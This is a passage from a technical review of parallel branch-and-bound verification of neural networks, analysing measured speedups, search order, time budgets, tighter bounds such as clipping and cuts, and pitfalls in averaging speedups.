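| Machines | 75 cities, minutes | Subproblems | 50 cities, minutes | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 fast | 29.65–29.82 | 260 | 0.82–0.85 | 12 |
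| 2 fast, 1 slow | 26.78–27.03 | 260 | 0.92–1.70 | 13–25 |
| 4 fast | 15.82–15.85 | 260 | 0.72–0.90 | 17–20 |
| 4 fast, 1 slow | 15.02–15.10 | 260 | 0.97–1.18 | 21–29 |
| 5 fast | 13.93–14.05 | 260 | 0.82–0.88 | 24 |

On the 75-city problem, the slow machine helped a little. On the 50-city problem, it made the search slower, and one run took twice as long. There were too few primary subproblems to occupy every machine, so some machines worked on unnecessary ones. If the slow machine took a primary subproblem, the whole search had to wait for that machine to finish. A verifier that runs on a mixture of old and new GPUs could slow down in the same way whenever few subproblems are open, which is always the case at the start.

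With 50 cities, going from two fast machines to five doubled the number of subproblems from 12 to 24, so the search took about the same time.

### Why proofs are more predictable than optimisation

In an optimisation search, the threshold for discarding a subproblem is the value of the best solution found so far. Each better solution can rule out more subproblems, so finding one early saves work in the rest of the search. A verifier's threshold is zero from the start, and nothing it finds in one branch changes the threshold in another.

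Suppose that the property is true, and that each subproblem's bound and split depend only on the phase decisions between the root and that subproblem. The whole tree is then fixed before the search begins, because those decisions determine whether each subproblem closes and, if it doesn't, how it splits. There is no counterexample that could end the search early, so every order visits the same subproblems. If bounding them all takes W seconds of work, p workers need at least W/p seconds, and the speedup can't exceed p.

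The standard algorithm gives its bounding procedure and splitting rule only the network, the property and the phase decisions of the current subproblem (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*). The tree for the toy property y ≤ 0.4 therefore has five subproblems, whatever order the workers take them in.

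Adding workers can still slow the search of a fixed tree slightly, because some orders of solving its subproblems take more rounds than others. Li and Wah give an example with 15 subproblems that four workers finish in five rounds and five workers finish in six. The effect is negligible in a large tree. For the full tree with 21 levels and 2,097,151 subproblems, 1,024 workers need at least 2,048 rounds. By the scheduling bound T₁/P + T∞, 1,025 workers need at most 2,067, so the extra worker can't increase the number of rounds by more than 1%.

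A fixed tree also makes the speedup easier to predict. Li and Wah's estimate for best-first search depends on the tree's average width w, the number of necessary subproblems divided by the number of levels. With p workers, the speedup is at least about

p / (1 + (p − 1)/w).

Tests on two knapsack problems with 256 workers compared the formula with measured efficiency. For a tree with an average width of 2,023, the formula gives a minimum efficiency of 89%, and the measured efficiency was 93%. For a width of 188, the minimum is 42%, and the measured efficiency was 48%. In verification, the same estimate applies to a proof whose tree doesn't depend on the search order.

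Hardware can still produce a superlinear speedup in running time. Two processors have twice as much cache as one, so data that one processor has to fetch repeatedly from main memory may fit in the combined cache. A larger cluster may keep in memory a list of open subproblems that a single machine has to write to disk. In both cases, the number of subproblems stays the same, but each one takes less time.

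### When the tree depends on the workers

Real verifiers don't always meet the condition that bounds and splits depend only on a subproblem's own path. Sharing cuts or learned conflicts between branches breaks it. Suppose the left half of a tree has 1,000 subproblems and the right half has ten, and solving those ten produces conflicts that rule out everything on the left. One worker that starts on the left visits 1,010 subproblems, while two workers can finish in about 10 steps. The opening example has the same numbers, but here the property is true. If the useful conflicts instead come from the first ten subproblems on the left and rule out the right half, the second worker saves very little time.

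Sharing a valid fact can lengthen the search. The closest equivalent in the classic literature is the dominance test, which discards a subproblem if another one is sure to contain a solution at least as good. In an example from Li and Wah, two workers use this test to discard one subproblem early. A single worker searches that subproblem before the test can rule it out, and finds a solution that lets it discard a much larger subtree elsewhere. The two workers never find that solution, so they have to search the larger subtree.

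The time budgets in Marabou's parallel mode have a similar effect. Suppose a subproblem takes 95 seconds and has a budget of 100. If extra workers on the same machine compete for memory access and slow each other down by 10%, the subproblem needs 104.5 seconds, so it times out and Marabou cuts it into four. If each piece takes 30 seconds, the total work is 220 seconds instead of 95, including the 100 seconds spent before the timeout. The number of workers also affects the tree more directly, since Marabou begins by cutting the query into as many pieces as there are processors.

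On a GPU, the search tree can depend on how subproblems are batched. A program that tunes the slope variables of many subproblems together might stop the whole batch once the average bound has almost stopped improving, so a subproblem's bound depends on which others are in its batch. In the toy network, the best slope, α = 1/6, gives a root bound of 0.667, which proves y ≤ 0.7 without any splits. If tuning stops at α = 0.25, the bound is 0.833, and the verifier has to split. A larger batch could therefore produce a larger or smaller tree even when branches share no facts. Giving each subproblem its own stopping rule avoids this but may leave some batch slots idle.

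### Violated properties and the order of the search

When the property is false, the search ends as soon as it finds a counterexample, so the number of subproblems it visits depends on the order in which it visits them, even if the tree is fixed. *Parallel State-space Search for a First Solution with Consistent Linear Speedups* (1990) covers this kind of search, where any one solution is enough. With earlier methods, speedups ranged from sublinear to superlinear and varied from one run to the next, and adding processors sometimes slowed the search down. The paper's method assigns priorities to the parts of the search, and its speedups were consistently close to the number of processors.

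Zhang and colleagues measured how much the order matters in neural network verification. Their verifier, Oliva, uses the same linear-programming bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons as their baseline. The only difference is which subproblem comes next. The baseline takes them first come, first served, which amounts to going through the tree level by level. Oliva gives every unresolved subproblem a score,

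λ × depth/K + (1 − λ) × bound/(lowest bound),

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network and λ is 0.5 by default. A deep subproblem with a very negative bound scores highest. The reasoning is that deep subproblems have fewer relaxed neurons, so a negative bound there is more likely to be due to a real counterexample. A greedy version of Oliva always follows the higher score down the tree. Another version sometimes picks a branch at random, but does so less and less often as the search goes on.

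The tests covered 690 queries on five image classifiers, with eight processor cores and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The baseline solved 276 queries, the randomised version of Oliva 510 and the greedy version 539. The greedy version solved all but eight of the queries that the baseline solved, plus 271 others.

The results for proved and violated properties fit the fixed-threshold argument. On proved properties, both versions of Oliva took about as long as the baseline. On violated ones, the greedy version's median speedup was about 2.5 for the network with 3,172 ReLUs and about 3 for the one with 6,756. Most of the 271 additional queries probably involved violated properties too, since reordering a fixed tree can't help much with a proof that the baseline couldn't finish in time.

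A good general rule for ordering subproblems can still be wrong for a particular query. In the worst case, greedy Oliva took about 50 times as long as the baseline, presumably because its scores put other subproblems ahead of the one containing the counterexample.

The selection of queries may exaggerate the benefit. For each image, Zhang and colleagues first tried a perturbation of 8/255 of the brightness range and accepted the first size that required branching. This may favour large perturbations, for which the property is more often false. α,β-CROWN solved 307 queries, but it was at a disadvantage on a CPU-only machine. The comparison with the baseline is more informative because it isolates the effect of search order.

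This effect makes parallel speedups on violated properties hard to interpret. If four workers find a counterexample ten times faster than one worker searching level by level, the single worker might have achieved much of that gain by searching in a better order.

Workers could also each run the whole search independently, making their own random choices. Zhang and colleagues compared repeated runs of randomised Oliva with ABONN, an earlier verifier with a fixed rule for exploring the tree, on 34 violated queries. For one query, repeated runs of Oliva found a counterexample, but ABONN found none even when they let it run past the time limit.

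Suppose that a run has a 10% chance of finding a counterexample in 10 seconds and otherwise takes 1,000 seconds. The average time is 901 seconds for one worker and 15 seconds for fifty, a speedup of about 60. But one worker that restarts every 10 seconds needs only 100 seconds on average, and the fifty workers are about seven times faster than that.

### Why average speedups can mislead

A few lucky queries can dominate an average speedup. In Lai and Sahni's experiment with 100 objects, the mean speedup on two workers was 2.19, which looks superlinear. But one instance became 14.6 times faster, and the mean of the other 59 is 1.98. Greedy Oliva's mean speedup over its baseline was 7.27, but the median was 2.21. The largest speedup, 81, came from a query on which the baseline ran for about its full 1,000-second limit. If the baseline had not finished by then, the true speedup is larger than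 81 by an unknown amount.

*On The Efficiency Of Parallel Backtracking* analyses the average case because individual runs of parallel search are known to produce anomalies. Even over many queries, the method of averaging matters. Suppose a tree has 1,000 subproblems in each half and a single counterexample, equally likely to be at any of the 2,000 positions. One worker searches the left half and then the right, while two workers search one half each.

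| Way of averaging | Speedup with two workers |
|---|---|
| Total time of one worker divided by total time of two | 2.0 |
| Geometric mean of the speedups | 2.0 |
| Arithmetic mean of the speedups | 4.7 |

The second worker halves the total time, as expected. But the arithmetic mean of the individual speedups is 4.7, because a counterexample near the start of the right half produces a speedup in the hundreds, while no speedup can fall below 1.

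Another problem is that the average speedup depends on the benchmark's mix of proved and violated properties. Suppose that eight workers are 5 times faster on every proof and 20 times faster on every violated property. The mean speedup is 6.5 if a tenth of the queries are violated and 12.5 if half are, although the verifier and the hardware are the same. The second figure exceeds the number of workers, but each proof is still only 5 times faster.

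Leaving out queries that one worker can't finish in time also introduces a bias. It removes the hardest proofs, which have the most work to divide, and the counterexamples that only multiple workers found in time.

Reporting speedups separately for the two kinds of property avoids the mixing problem, and subproblem counts help explain any unusual speedups that remain. If eight workers prove a property ten times faster while visiting the same number of subproblems, the likely cause is cache or memory. If they visit fewer, the tree must have changed, which may be due to the program's shared facts, time limits or stopping rules.

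## What speedups have been measured?

Most published timings compare one verifier with another. Far fewer compare the same program on the same queries with different amounts of hardware, and those results vary widely. In one experiment from a 2020 paper, running times kept falling as workers were added, up to more than a hundred. In another experiment from that paper, a verifier solved fewer queries on eight processor cores than on one.

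### Marabou on eight cores

Both results come from Wu and colleagues' parallel version of Marabou. The larger experiment used ACAS Xu networks, digit classifiers and two networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. Each run had a one-hour limit.

| Queries solved | ACAS Xu (180) | Taxiway (200) | Digits (300) | All (680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
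| Eight cores, input splitting | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| Eight cores, phase splitting | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| Eight cores, best settings | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |

The best settings split on inputs for ACAS Xu and on phases for the other networks, and they add two techniques. One chooses which phase of a split neuron to search first. The other, a preprocessing step, tentatively fixes each unstable neuron in one phase and gives Marabou two seconds to prove that no counterexample exists with the neuron in that phase. If Marabou succeeds, the search does not have to split on that neuron. The cores can share these attempts, but the step delays easy queries. Marabou with preprocessing was behind Marabou without it for about the first 500 seconds.

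Eight cores with the best settings solved 107 more queries than one core, an increase of 23%. Part of that gain may come from the two techniques, which the single-core run didn't use. The eight-core runs could also use eight hours of processor time per query instead of one. Someone with many queries could instead run eight at once on the same cores, with a limit of eight hours each, but nobody knows how many of the 680 queries that would solve.

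The speedup was large on some queries. The verifier found counterexamples for 34 taxiway queries both on one core and on eight cores with phase splitting, presumably for the same queries. The total time fell from 4,591 seconds on one core to 433 on eight, a speedup of 10.6. Because these properties are all false, the superlinear speedup probably comes from a search order that happened to reach counterexamples sooner.

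### Why a poor split loses

Wu and colleagues observed that one or both pieces of a split query often take about as long as the original, or longer. When this happens, Marabou's time budgets can greatly increase the computation needed.

Suppose that a query about a digit classifier with 200 neurons takes 100 seconds on one core, and that cutting the input region doesn't make it any easier. Marabou starts with eight pieces, one per core, and gives each a budget of 20 seconds (a tenth of a second per neuron). All eight time out, so it cuts each into four and raises the budget by half:

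| Round | Pieces | Budget, seconds | Result | Core-seconds used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | all time out | 160 |
| 2 | 32 | 30 | all time out | 960 |
| 3 | 128 | 45 | all time out | 5,760 |
| 4 | 512 | 67.5 | all time out | 34,560 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 101.25 | all solved | 204,800 |

The eight cores take 8.6 hours to solve a query that one core solves in under two minutes. Real splits are rarely this useless, but halving the range of one pixel out of 784 can be almost as useless.

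The bound on wasted attempts doesn't rule this out. With these settings, the search starts with eight attempts, and every time-out adds four more. If the property is true, t time-outs therefore lead to 4t + 8 attempts in total, so fewer than a quarter of the attempts can time out. In the 8.6-hour example, 680 of 2,728 attempts time out, but almost all the slowdown comes from the 2,048 that succeed.

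The bound is also based on the number of attempts, not the time they take. If the first eight attempts time out after 20 seconds each and the 32 smaller pieces then take 2 seconds each, the failed attempts are a fifth of the total but use 71% of the processor time.

Unequal pieces, such as the earlier pair of 10 and 300 seconds, are a milder problem. To find balanced splits, Marabou calculates each unstable neuron's polarity. For a neuron whose sum ranges from a to b, this is

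(a + b) / (b − a).

A range symmetric around zero has polarity 0. A range from −1 to 9 has polarity 0.8, and switching that neuron off leaves a much narrower range than switching it on, so the "off" piece is probably much easier. Marabou picks the neuron with polarity closest to 0. It considers only the first 5% of unfixed neurons, because neurons in early layers affect more of the network. In the toy network, the polarities are 0 for the first neuron and −1/3 for the second, so the rule would choose the first, which is the better split.

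### A thousand cloud workers

Wu and colleagues tested scaling by running Marabou on Amazon's cloud with between 4 and 1,000 workers. They used five hard ACAS Xu queries with true properties, split on inputs, and took the median of three runs for each query. The cloud version was about as fast as the ordinary version with the same number of workers, so the cloud platform added little overhead. The mean time fell steadily as the number of workers rose past a hundred, and flattened only when runs were down to a few minutes.

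"Steadily" here means that the time falls along a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Each doubling of the workers then divides the time by the same factor, which can be less than two. Going from 4 to 128 workers takes five doublings, so a factor of 2 would give a speedup of 32 and a factor of 1.6 would give only 10.5, but the line would be straight in both cases.

Efficiency at 1,000 workers must have been low. Four cores could solve each of these queries in under two hours, which is at most 28,800 core-seconds. That work would take at most 29 seconds if it were divided perfectly among 1,000 workers. If the runs took three minutes, the efficiency compared with four workers was at most 16%.

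The time budgets probably explain some of the flattening. The first budget was 5 seconds, and each later one was 1.5 times as long. If Marabou has to cut a part of the input region five times, the time-outs therefore take 66 seconds before the sixth attempt starts, however many workers are free. The start-up phase, when there are fewer subproblems than workers, adds to the delay.

Wu and colleagues selected the queries from those that four cores had already solved within two hours, so the test measures how much sooner an answer arrives, but doesn't show whether 1,000 workers can solve queries that four can't. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which is the best case for input splitting. They leave phase splitting on this scale to future work.

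The runs didn't all search the same tree either, because Marabou made more pieces after a time-out when it had more workers. It made 4 pieces with 4 workers and 16 with 1,000.

### Processor cores against a GPU

Xu and colleagues tested a different kind of parallelism in 2020. They ran their verifier on one, two, four and eight processor cores without a GPU, and then on one core with a GPU. The matrix multiplication library divided each multiplication among the cores, which did not take separate subproblems.

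Running time fell with more cores, but less than proportionally, which the paper attributes to the library and the hardware. The only processor it names, an Intel i7-7700K, has four physical cores that can each run two threads. If this test also used that processor, going from four to eight added no arithmetic units. One core with a GPU was much faster than eight cores, and the gap was larger for the wider and deeper networks, whose matrix operations give a GPU more to do.

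Their headline speedups, up to 44, are relative to BaBSR, an older verifier that solves a linear program for every subproblem on one processor core. That comparison changes the bounding method and the hardware together. A second experiment partly separates them by running the new method on the GPU with one subproblem at a time:

| Queries | BaBSR, seconds | New method, one at a time | New method, batches | Gain before batching | Gain from batching |
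|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, easy | 522 | 94 | 12 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Small network, medium | 1,335 | 362 | 42 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| Small network, hard | 2,875 | 1,384 | 634 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wide network | 3,326 | 737 | 375 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Deep network | 2,855 | 287 | 82 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

The gain before batching still includes the effects of both the new bounds and the GPU. The new bounds must account for some of it, because the verifier was also significantly faster than BaBSR on a single core without a GPU. When Xu and colleagues used batches but didn't tune the slope variables, the program took 4% to 12% longer than BaBSR on every set of queries, even though it had a GPU and BaBSR didn't.

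For the small network, batching appears to help least on the hard queries, but time-outs hide some of its effect. The full verifier timed out on 13% of these queries. If each time-out counts as 3,600 seconds, time-outs contribute 468 of the 634 seconds in the average, and the queries that finished took about 191 seconds on average. Solving the finished queries instantly would only lower the overall average to 468 seconds.

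### Busy cores slow each other down

Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, found that running separate queries on separate cores can slow down each query. They ran 16 queries at a time on a machine with 20 cores and restricted Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, to one thread per query. The same queries took much less time on average when only about four cores were busy. They give no figures for the difference, but they warn anyone who repeats their experiments to take it into account.

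*Could We Use a Million Cores to Solve an Integer Program?* (Koch, Ralphs and Shinano, 2012), a study of mixed-integer solvers, describes two possible causes of limited parallel speedup. Cores in one machine share a limited connection to main memory. Some processors also raise their clock speed when most of their cores are idle, so starting a second job can slow down the first.

The measured speedup depends on whether researchers time the single worker on an idle machine or a busy one. Suppose a query takes one worker 100 seconds on an otherwise idle machine and 130 seconds when other jobs occupy the remaining cores. If eight workers finish it in 20 seconds, the speedup is 5 relative to the idle baseline and 6.5 relative to the busy one.

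Timings also vary between machines. When Xu and colleagues reran BaBSR on the hard queries from Lu and Kumar, the average time was 8% lower than the original paper reported. The average time for another of the original programs, on the easy queries, was 15% higher than reported. A difference of 10% or 15% between timings in two papers is therefore very weak evidence that one program is faster.

### Mixed-integer solvers

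Researchers have measured parallel scaling in mixed-integer programming for much longer than in neural network verification. According to Koch and colleagues, going from one thread to 12 made the solvers of the time about three times faster on average, an efficiency of 25%.

Some of those problems had small search trees, which leave little work to divide among threads. Koch and colleagues therefore ran Gurobi on five problems with large trees, using up to 32 threads on a 32-core machine. At 32 threads, the best speedup was about 10 (an efficiency of 0.3), and the typical speedup was nearer 3 (an efficiency of 0.1). Serial steps can't explain these low speedups, because reading the problem, preprocessing it and solving the root took much less than 1% of the time.

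To find the cause, they measure how many subproblems the search processes and how many each thread processes per second. The rate per thread held up fairly well as they added threads, but the number of subproblems often rose sharply, reaching as much as 30 times the sequential count for two of the problems. The one problem whose search tree stayed about the same size also scaled most predictably.

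The same breakdown helps explain the speedup that Xu and colleagues measured. On the easy queries, BaBSR processed 585 branches in 522 seconds, and their verifier processed 2,589 in 12 seconds. Their verifier was almost 200 times faster per branch but needed 4.4 times as many branches, so it was only 44 times faster overall.

A verifier's tree should grow less than Gurobi's, because its threshold for discarding subproblems is fixed from the start. A supercomputer test in the same study comes closer to that situation. Koch and colleagues gave the solver the optimal solution in advance and ran one very hard problem twice:

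| | 4,096 cores | 7,168 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Time, hours | 42.3 | 30.7 |
| Subproblems, millions | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Share of processor time spent idle | 4% | 7% |

With 1.75 times as many cores, the search was 1.38 times faster, an efficiency of 0.79. The number of subproblems rose by just 6%, and knowing the solution may not be the main reason, since Koch and colleagues say it affects running times less than one might expect.

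The efficiency of 0.79 is also relative to 4,096 cores, and the efficiency relative to one core could be much lower. Nobody can measure that for problems this hard. Another problem in the study took 36 years of processor time, or less than a week on 2,048 cores.

### Programs that list every region

Some exact tools split the input region wherever a neuron changes phase and compute the possible outputs of every piece. The pieces are independent, so the method is easy to parallelise. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes one such tool, nnenum, as splitting ReLU cases in parallel on an ordinary processor. Another is the exact method in *NNV* (2020), which represents each piece as a "star set", a shape that takes little computation to pass through a linear layer or cut in two. Timings of either tool on increasing numbers of cores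 are hard to find.

*Hyperlyve* (2026) is a program that lists all the linear regions of a network and uses them to prove that a control system is stable. Each region of one layer contains its own set of regions of the next layer, so workers can explore different regions without checking whether another worker has already explored them. On a 64-core machine, it listed the 39,835 regions of an ACAS Xu network in 8.0 seconds, while two rival tools took 350 and 1,212 seconds. For a network with eight inputs and 6.4 million regions, it took under 16 minutes, while both rivals timed out after an hour.

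These are comparisons between tools, so they don't separate the effect of the 64 cores from that of the algorithm. On ACAS Xu, the speedup over the faster rival is a factor of 44, less than the number of cores, so better hardware use could in principle explain all of it, though a better algorithm could also explain most of it. *Hyperlyve* took 4.6 seconds on three of the smallest networks, which had 236 to 734 regions, and a rival was faster on each, which suggests that overhead may matter at this size.

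Comparing a program with its own non-parallel version measures the effect of parallelism more cleanly. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reports an average speedup of 4.8 on an ACAS Xu property from processing many regions together. But the program it tests estimates the probability of an unsafe output and ignores regions below a certain size, so it solves a different problem from an exact verifier.

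### One query on several GPUs

The obvious next step for the leading verifiers is to divide one query's subproblems among several GPUs, and testing this would be the best way to learn about their future performance. Published timings from 2025 or 2026 that compare the same verifier on one, two and four GPUs are hard to find.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin's work is the closest in subject, but it splits the network's weights or matrix calculations across two GPUs to save memory. They mention that researchers have studied splitting the search tree across GPUs but give no timings. Deng and colleagues ran their verifier on four GPUs but compared it with a different verifier, which doesn't isolate the effect of the extra GPUs.

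A hard proof with a fixed tree and thousands of open subproblems will probably speed up by a factor close to the number of GPUs, at least for a small number of them. This is still a prediction, based on theory and on tests with CPU cores.

### How to read a speedup curve

Time-outs can distort an average in either direction. On the digit queries with false properties, Marabou solved 11 on one core, averaging 214 seconds, and 29 on eight cores with the best settings, averaging 667 seconds. Averages that leave out the time-outs make eight cores look three times slower than one, even though they solved the easy queries plus many harder ones. Counting each time-out as the full limit makes the slower program look better than it is. Comparing the number of queries solved within each time limit avoids both errors.

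Measuring speedup against a slow baseline can overstate the benefit of parallelism. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the verifiers Neurify and Marabou each ran on eight cores. Neurify proved 133 of the ACAS Xu properties in an average of 11 seconds each, while Marabou with input splitting proved 130 in an average of 377 seconds each. Even if Marabou had run eight times faster on eight cores than on one, it would still have been much slower than Neurify on those queries. A useful speedup figure compares the parallel program with the fastest known single-worker method for the same queries.

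The two runs also have to do the same work. In early tests by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two GPUs appeared to have a 27-fold advantage over one, apparently in memory use. They traced it to two features enabled only in the single-GPU version, which could enlarge its batches automatically and discard subproblems partway through a round. The two versions were therefore processing different sets of subproblems. The advantage disappeared when both versions used the same fixed batch size and had those features disabled.

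The corrected test still can't measure progress toward a proof, because it stops after ten rounds. In that time it processed 6,236 subproblems with a batch size of 512 and 49,888, exactly eight times as many, with a batch size of 4,096. Some of the extra subproblems may have been unnecessary, since a program that fills a large batch early has to split subproblems before it knows which ones need splitting. Measuring how much of the extra work was useful would require a run that continues to the end of the proof.

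## When does a tighter bound save more time than extra machines?

In De Palma and colleagues' test, recomputing the intermediate bounds for every subproblem cut the number of subproblems by a factor of 2.8 but made each one take 3.0 times as long, so the search became slightly slower. If each had taken only 2.5 times as long, the tighter bounds would have saved time.

The general rule follows from the formula for running time. If a query needs N subproblems that take c seconds each, p workers at efficiency E finish in

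T = N·c / (pE)

seconds. Suppose that a tighter bound divides N by r and multiplies c by g. The search becomes r/g times faster, so the tighter bound pays if r > g. To get the same speedup from hardware alone, one would need r/g times as many workers at the same efficiency.

Some methods do their extra work only once, before the first split. If this takes F seconds and doesn't change c, it saves time when

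F < (N − N/r)·c / (pE).

A tighter bound saves less search time as the number of workers grows. For example, a minute of preprocessing that halves a 1,000-second search saves 440 seconds on one worker. A hundred workers could finish the original search in 10 seconds, so the same preprocessing would delay the result unless they could share it.

The main argument for tighter bounds is that r, the factor by which they shrink the search tree, can be large. In the worst case, settling m neurons at the root makes the tree 2^m times smaller, and matching this through parallelism requires 2^m times as many workers.

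The saving is usually much smaller. In a lopsided tree, where one child closes at every split, settling ten neurons removes at most 20 subproblems. If the tree grows by a factor of b per unstable neuron, settling ten neurons gives r = b¹⁰, which is 2.6 for b = 1.1 and only 1.1 for b = 1.01. If settling those neurons doubles the time spent on each subproblem, it therefore saves time overall when b = 1.1 but not when b = 1.01.

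### Updating frozen intermediate bounds

Verifiers based on bound propagation usually compute the intermediate bounds, those on hidden neurons, once at the root and then keep them fixed. Zhou and colleagues explain that hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so updating all their bounds takes more time than it saves. In their example, a full update takes 10 seconds and a faster one takes 0.3, so the full update must leave about 1/33 as many subproblems to match the faster one's total time. In a full binary tree, that means removing about five more levels.

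Another of their examples shows how frozen bounds cause unnecessary splits. The network has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1, and computes

f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

Over the whole region, z₂ lies between −13 and 5. In the subproblem where neuron 1 is off, the verifier has to prove f ≥ 0. The condition z₁ ≤ 0 leaves only a small corner of the region, where z₂ is at most −3, so neuron 2 is also off and f is exactly 0.

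A verifier with frozen bounds still uses the line for the old range, ReLU(z₂) ≤ 5(z₂ + 13)/18. Even if it uses z₁ ≤ 0 when it bounds the output, it can prove no better than f ≥ −2.8, so it has to split neuron 2.

Zhou and colleagues' method, Clip-and-Verify, avoids this split by using the condition to shrink the input box. They call this relaxed clipping. Since z₁ ≤ 0 means x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6 and x₂ is at most 1, x₁ can be at most 1. Similarly, x₂ has to be at least 5/7. The program then re-evaluates the linear inequalities it saved for the hidden neurons, this time on the smaller box. It finds that z₂ is at most 5 − 5/7 − 7 ≈ −2.7, which settles neuron 2. With both neurons off, the subproblem closes. (Zhou and colleagues still get a bound of −2 at this point, because they relax neuron 1 with a slope of 1 instead of treating it as off. The property fails in the other half of the tree, where the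 input (2, 1) gives f = −1.)

The saved inequalities express each neuron directly in terms of the inputs, so a GPU can re-evaluate every layer at once. A full update has to go through the layers in order, but it adapts the inequalities to the new ranges and can give tighter bounds.

Complete clipping is more precise but takes more computation. It bounds each neuron separately under the split conditions, without first replacing the remaining region with a box. In the example, it finds the exact maximum of −3. With a single condition, the program calculates the bound by sorting one number per input. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. On a hard ACAS Xu query, this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and was about as accurate.

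Clipping also works with input splitting. The lower bound on the output is a linear function of the inputs, and the property is already proved wherever that function is at least zero. The program clips away as much of this proved region as it can before it bounds the child subproblems.

### Clipping on both sides of the break-even point

Zhou and colleagues' results include cases where clipping saves time and cases where it doesn't. The lsnc benchmark is about the stability of small neural controllers, and nn4sys is about networks that do jobs inside computer systems, such as database lookups. Every version of the verifier solved the same number of queries on each benchmark, 40 and 194. The table gives r and g relative to the verifier without clipping, with g calculated from the total times:

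| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems, millions | r | g | Time, seconds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | None | 142.3 | | | 115 | |
| lsnc | Relaxed | 66.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 98 | 1.17 |
| lsnc | Complete | 5.3 | 26.7 | 19.5 | 84 | 1.37 |
| nn4sys | None | 4.4 | | | 1,581 | |
| nn4sys | Relaxed | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1,166 | 1.36 |
| nn4sys | Complete | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 2,846 | 0.56 |

On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but made the search only 1.37 times faster. A second GPU could save more time than clipping if it ran at 70% efficiency or better. The g value of 19.5 probably overstates the time added by clipping itself, because it also includes start-up time and the effect of smaller batches. On nn4sys, complete clipping removed slightly more subproblems than relaxed clipping but took 2.4 times as long.

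In the ACAS Xu results, whether complete clipping saves time also depends on how hard the query is. On the easy queries, it cut the average number of subproblems from 12,615 to 6,350, but the mean time rose from 1.03 to 1.10 seconds. On one hard query, it cut the number of subproblems from 5.5 million to 112,000 and the time from 19.2 to 3.6 seconds. Another query took 6.9 seconds with complete clipping, while the ordinary verifier reached the 120-second time limit. Zhou and colleagues report that total time on this benchmark fell from 281 to 169 seconds, but the first figure appears to include that time-out, in which case one query accounts for nearly all of the gain.

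The clearest successes are three stability proofs for control systems, each with a three-day limit. Without clipping, the verifier finished none of them. For a controller that flies a quadrotor in two dimensions, the proof took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 with complete clipping. Finishing in 22 hours without clipping would have required at least 3.3 times as many GPUs, and possibly far more.

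Complete clipping doesn't have to cover every neuron. On a benchmark of image classifiers with 200 labels, Zhou and colleagues varied how many neurons per layer the program refined:

| Neurons refined per layer | Mean subproblems | Mean time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 388 | 16.2 |
| 20 | 342 | 15.1 |
| All | 278 | 22.7 |

Refining all neurons instead of 20 reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 1.23 but raised the time by half. On lsnc, by contrast, the time fell steadily from 13.4 to 7.7 seconds as the share of refined neurons rose from none to all. Zhou and colleagues write that refining some neurons saved up to 19% of the time on one smaller image classifier. But in their figures, the mean time rose from 4.20 to 4.24 seconds with 20 refined neurons per layer, although the program also verified two more queries.

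### Cuts from closed subproblems

BICCOS, the algorithm in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, has to shorten a conflict before the resulting cut can help elsewhere in the same tree. It ranks the conflict's splits by how much each improved the bound, drops the least useful ones and recomputes the bound. If the remaining splits still prove the property, they give a stronger cut, and BICCOS tries to shorten the conflict further. Each attempt requires an extra bound computation.

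On two benchmarks with networks of 14.4 to 31.6 million weights, BICCOS verified 125 and 140 queries, compared with 119 and 135 without cuts. Cuts from a mixed-integer solver gave no improvement (119 and 134) because the solver is too slow on networks of this size. When Zhou and colleagues reran BICCOS, it verified only 121 and 138 queries. On the first benchmark, the average number of subproblems fell from 1,536 to 770, but the mean time per verified query rose from 8.15 to 8.75 seconds. The two additional queries may explain part of the increase.

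BICCOS can also use parallel hardware to look for cuts. Before the main search, it grows several shallow trees at once, each with different splits, and applies the cuts from each tree to all the others. It then continues with one tree. With this extra step, BICCOS verified more queries on two of ten benchmarks and fewer on four.

### Inequalities that link neurons

Straight lines around individual neurons can't express how the neurons depend on each other. In the toy network with z₁ = 2x₁ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, every input satisfies

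ReLU(z₂) ≤ ½ ReLU(z₁),

because x₂ is never negative. Adding this inequality gives y ≤ −½ ReLU(z₁) ≤ 0, which proves y ≤ 0.4 with one subproblem instead of five.

Finding such inequalities takes time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* describes a method that looks for them among only two or three neurons, chosen by a score similar to those used to choose splits. It considers 4 combinations of coefficients for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, and bounds each one under every combination of phases. For the toy network, this would take about as much computation as the whole search. The method saves time when a long search can reuse the results, so Marabou's implementation runs only before the first split. Repeating it for every subproblem would take too long.

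In tests on 344 queries with a limit of 235 minutes each, ordinary Marabou solved 202 and the new method solved 301. A version that looked for inequalities among nearly all neurons solved only 94. Ordinary Marabou was faster on dozens of easy queries, where the new method's preprocessing was mostly wasted.

The more thorough version did better on one network. It solved all 36 queries in an average of 108 minutes, while the partial method solved 29 in an average of 54 seconds. With a one-hour limit, the thorough version would probably have done worse there too.

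### Settling neurons with a solver

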